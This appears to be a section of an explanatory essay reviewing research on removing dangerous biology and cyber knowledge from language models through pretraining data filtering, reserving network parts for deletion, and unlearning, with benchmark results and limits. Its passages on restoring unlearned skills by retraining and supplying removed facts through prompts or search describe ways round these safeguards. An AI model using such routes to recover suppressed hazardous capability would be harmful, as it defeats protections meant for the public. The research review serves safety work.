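O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough public test in *Deep Ignorance*. They filtered pretraining text to try to remove knowledge related to biological threats, choosing material harmless enough to study openly. They compiled a list of scientific terms from 24,453 biology papers and kept all documents that rarely used those terms, about 92% of the text. The stricter filter dropped all the remaining documents, while the milder one dropped only those that a small language model classified as relevant. Even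 the version that used the most compute added less than 1% to the compute needed for training.

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each and tested them on the biology questions from WMDP. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original questions, where chance is 25%, so they first removed questions that other models could guess from the answer options alone. They also used a second format, in which the model never sees the options side by side and researchers compare the probability it assigns to each one. Chance is 25% in that format too.

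| Test | Unfiltered model | Four filtered models |
|---|---|---|
| Threat-related biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 34.0–36.8% |
| Threat-related biology, options scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4–26.8% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 44.9% | 43.2–44.8% |
| Average of four general benchmarks | 56.1% | 55.5–57.9% |

The filtered models performed at about chance when each answer option was scored separately. On multiple choice, they lost between a third and a half of the unfiltered model's advantage over chance. Some of the remaining advantage may come from skill at guessing, or from ordinary biology that the filter rightly left in.

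The average score on general tests stayed about the same. It rose in some models, mainly because of one test that asks for the last word of a passage, but MMLU scores fell in all four filtered models, by up to 1.8 points. Those drops could be due to chance, to the biology questions in MMLU, or to a slight real loss of general ability.

Further training is another way to tell a missing skill from a hidden one, since a hidden skill should come back quickly. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on roughly 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject, over ten times as much as safeguards added after pretraining had withstood.

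Teaching the models false biology failed to weaken the skill further. It often raised their scores on the threat-related questions, perhaps because any text about biology made the answers easier to guess.

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model's pretraining data. The model's accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, so it lost a third of its advantage over chance. Its scores on general knowledge, code and prose did not drop significantly.

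The classifier that best recognized harmful documents in a preliminary test did badly at filtering real training data. When Chen and colleagues added it as a second check, the resulting model scored slightly higher on dangerous questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that the preliminary test, which used AI-written documents, was too unlike real web text.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used a filter that removes individual tokens and keeps the rest of the document. They removed medicine, as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, and tried to keep biology. They trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. An unfiltered model could predict medical text as well as the largest filtered model with about 1/30 as much computing if the filter dropped whole documents, and 1/7,000 as much if it dropped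 tokens.

After token filtering, the largest models scored near chance on two medical exams. The filtering lowered their biology scores slightly and had no visible effect on other sciences or the humanities. This fits Thomson's account of overlapping skills, in which removing one subject should most affect the subjects closest to it.

These results are compatible with a general ability, because Spearman's equation also includes a part specific to each test, and a filter removes that kind of specific knowledge. A clever student who never studied medicine still fails the medical exam. The experiments do rule out the strongest version of the deep explanation, in which the general level alone determines every score.

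It is also unclear how well filtering works in frontier models. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of the training data for its open-weight model. But Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that the large companies are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining. Readers can't tell from these companies' published scores what a filter achieved unless the companies also publish results for an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data.

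### Confining a skill to a part that can be deleted

A filter depends on accurate labels. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists several reasons why labelling is hard, including the many languages on the internet and passages that are harmful in one context but useful in another. The classifier that O'Brien and colleagues used can catch 98% of hazardous documents, but at that setting only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous.

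Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a method at Anthropic that tolerates labelling errors better. It works as follows:

1. Reserve a small part of the network for the unwanted subject. In the main experiment, this was about 3% of the attention heads (which move information between words) and 1.6% of the hidden units.
2. When the model trains on text labelled as unwanted, update only the reserved part.
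3. When it trains on text confidently labelled as safe, switch the reserved part off, so that the rest of the network learns to manage without it.
4. Train on all other text in the normal way.
5. At the end, set the reserved weights to zero.

The method still works when some unwanted text has no label. Once the reserved part holds most of what the model knows about a subject, further text on that subject mainly changes the same part. Shilov and colleagues measured this by removing Spanish from a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. In one run, 144 million tokens of Spanish were unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved part, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, which is less than 1% of the unlabelled text. A filter relying on the same labels would have left all 144 million tokens in the training data.

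They then trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and removed the model's knowledge of biology, the subject of 3.7% of the text. At any given level of general knowledge, their model was worse at biology than models trained with either of two filters. One filter also dropped every article on medicine, chemistry and the environment, which the new method could keep. The new method needed about 5% to 6% more computing to reach the same general performance.

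These models are tiny, and the researchers measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could do a task. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) tested larger models, with up to five billion parameters. One 800-million-parameter model had separate parts for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in the programming language Lisp. Deleting a part gave nearly the same result as filtering the training data, and the separation improved as the models grew. After a single training run, a company could give virologists a version with the virology part and everyone else a version without it.

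Michaud and colleagues found no distinct set of "Python neurons" in an ordinary model. Skills in a normally trained network may be tangled simply because nothing in training keeps them apart. The experiments that reserved parts of a network for specific knowledge, such as biology or Spanish, suggest that this tangling can be avoided for knowledge of that kind.

### Unlearning after training

Filtering and localisation both require training a new model. In 2024, Nathaniel Li and colleagues published WMDP together with RMU, an unlearning method that takes less compute because it only trains the finished model a little further. When the model reads hazardous text, this training pushes its activations (the numbers passed between layers) towards a random direction, which disrupts how it processes the text. The training also keeps the activations on harmless text close to what they were.

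RMU became a standard comparison for later methods, but it did poorly in later tests. Researchers have restored skills after filtering, localisation and unlearning, but unlearned skills generally take much less retraining to restore. Unlearning seems to disrupt the model's access to the knowledge more than the knowledge itself, so it falls somewhere between removing a skill and training the model to refuse to use it.

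The timing of unlearning matters more than the technique. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) used gradient ascent, an old unlearning method that trains a model to get worse at predicting chosen text. It mixed this method into pretraining on filtered data instead of applying it to a finished model. A one-billion-parameter model trained this way needed more than 20 times as much text to relearn medicine as one trained with filtering alone.

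### Biological models trained without viruses

Makers of specialised biological models have already released systems trained on filtered data. The training data for Evo 2, a model of DNA, leaves out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, animals and plants. The training data for an open version of the protein model ESM3 also left out a large set of viral proteins.

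Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested whether such exclusions work better or worse in large models, which had been unclear. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, they trained protein models of five sizes, from eight million to three billion parameters, with and without viral proteins. In one test, the models predicted how mutations affect a protein, and the researchers compared the predictions with laboratory measurements. For the largest model, filtering lowered the average rank correlation by 0.124 on viral proteins and did not affect it on other proteins.

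The loss varied a lot between virus families. Most of it came from the retroviruses, on which the unfiltered model had been unusually good, and this was the only family in which the researchers could be confident of any loss. A developer who looked only at the average could easily believe that the filter protected against viruses for which it had barely changed the model's performance.

The study also gives a rare direct estimate of how much general improvement carries over to a subject left out of training. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it. So about 36% of the improvement remained without viral training data (95% interval 13% to 60%). Some of that 36% may come from non-viral proteins that closely resemble viral ones, which this version of the filter left in.

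### Why biology is easier to separate than cyber attack

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works well for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents. Much of the dangerous knowledge in biology is of this kind. How a particular virus behaves after a particular change is largely an accident of evolution. Scientists discover it by experiment and report it in a few papers, and a model that has never seen those papers can't easily deduce it from textbook principles. Routine laboratory technique is different because anyone who works with cells needs it, so no filter could remove it without damaging the model's knowledge of ordinary biology.

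Offensive cyber skill has much more in common with harmless work. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) pairs each offensive capability with a defensive one. For example, it pairs writing malware with writing security tools, and avoiding detection with detecting attackers. Even a programmer with no interest in security has to understand how a program can fail in order to fix it.

In Thomson's model, the more skills a dangerous task shares with ordinary tasks, the less a filter can weaken it without harming them too. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that writing an exploit draws equally on 100 small skills, and that ordinary programming uses 90 of them. Removing the other ten leaves 90% of the ability to write exploits. To cut that ability in half, a developer would also have to remove 40 skills that programmers need. If a hazardous biology task drew equally on 100 skills and 60 of them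 were facts from rare papers, a filter could remove more than half of that ability without affecting other abilities. Removing the ten skills specific to exploits would matter much more if an attack needed every one of them.

Results from actual models are mixed. The developers of the Beam model left exploit collections, malware code and descriptions of attackers' methods out of its training data. They tested it on 50 hacking challenges from Irregular, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates its offensive skill as "competent but clearly bounded". The filtering evidently didn't remove the skill, but measuring how much it reduced the skill would require comparing Beam with an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data.

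Anthropic tried something similar with Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. ITPro quotes the company as saying it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities during training. The Decoder reported a big improvement in coding over Opus 4.6, while Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, judged cyber skill to be about the same as before. If both are right, coding improved without the usual gain in hacking. That is some evidence that developers can slow the growth of a skill in a frontier model, as is Opus 5's relative weakness at exploiting flaws. But holding a skill at its current level is easier than removing it. Developers may be able to separate the practised part of hacking from a model's general ability even if they can't separate the knowledge behind it.

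Tests of unlearning can make cyber skill look more separable from general ability than it is. The cyber questions in the WMDP benchmark draw on passages from the code-sharing site GitHub, and many concern everyday computing. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) examined a sample of 128 questions and judged that 20 tested no dangerous knowledge, including one that asked which command changes a file's permissions.

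This makes very low scores ambiguous. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that alters a model's activations while it runs and leaves its weights unchanged. The method cut the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on the cyber questions from 43.1% to 26.5%, with a loss of less than one point on MMLU. The model would have scored about 28% if it had fallen to chance on the dangerous cyber questions and kept its usual accuracy on the harmless ones, and 25% if it had fallen to chance on both. The actual score is between the two, so the method may well have suppressed some harmless computing knowledge. A model that fails questions about exploits may also still be able to write one.

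### What a model can look up or work out

A filtered model lacks certain facts but can still use them if someone supplies them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and their filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract with the answer. A person who can supply the right paper already has the information, so the model adds less than it would if it recalled the information itself. It could still help by explaining the paper or applying it to a new case. Filtering gives little protection when an agent can search the web, because it would find many of the missing facts by itself.

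A company that runs its own model could make use of this weakness by training the model without dual-use biology and connecting it to a database of that material only for trusted researchers.

A harder problem is that a model may learn the removed skill without anyone's help. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 learned basic French from occasional scraps of it in English training documents. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether dangerous capabilities can emerge from data that a filter has correctly passed as harmless. Models can sometimes infer a general fact from separate pieces of evidence in their training data, and a more capable model should be better at it.

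In the studies of medicine and viral proteins, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as the models grew. That gap doesn't measure the danger, which depends on what the filtered model can do, and the filtered protein models also improved with size. At the rate Maiwald and colleagues measured, a filtered model needs nearly three tenfold increases in size to gain what an unfiltered model gains from one such increase.

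Filtering may therefore delay a dangerous skill rather than permanently remove it. Anthropic's example of a year's ordinary progress is a ninefold rise in effective compute. At that pace, the 30-fold loss from document filtering equals about a year and a half of progress, and the 7,000-fold loss from token filtering equals about four years. Both figures come from small models and a harmless subject, so they are only a rough guide to how filtering would affect frontier models.

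The delay would probably be shorter in cyber than in biology. A model trained without any text about a kind of exploit can guess, run the code and try again, thousands of times if necessary. It may also be able to guess a missing fact about a virus, but only a laboratory experiment can show whether the guess is right.
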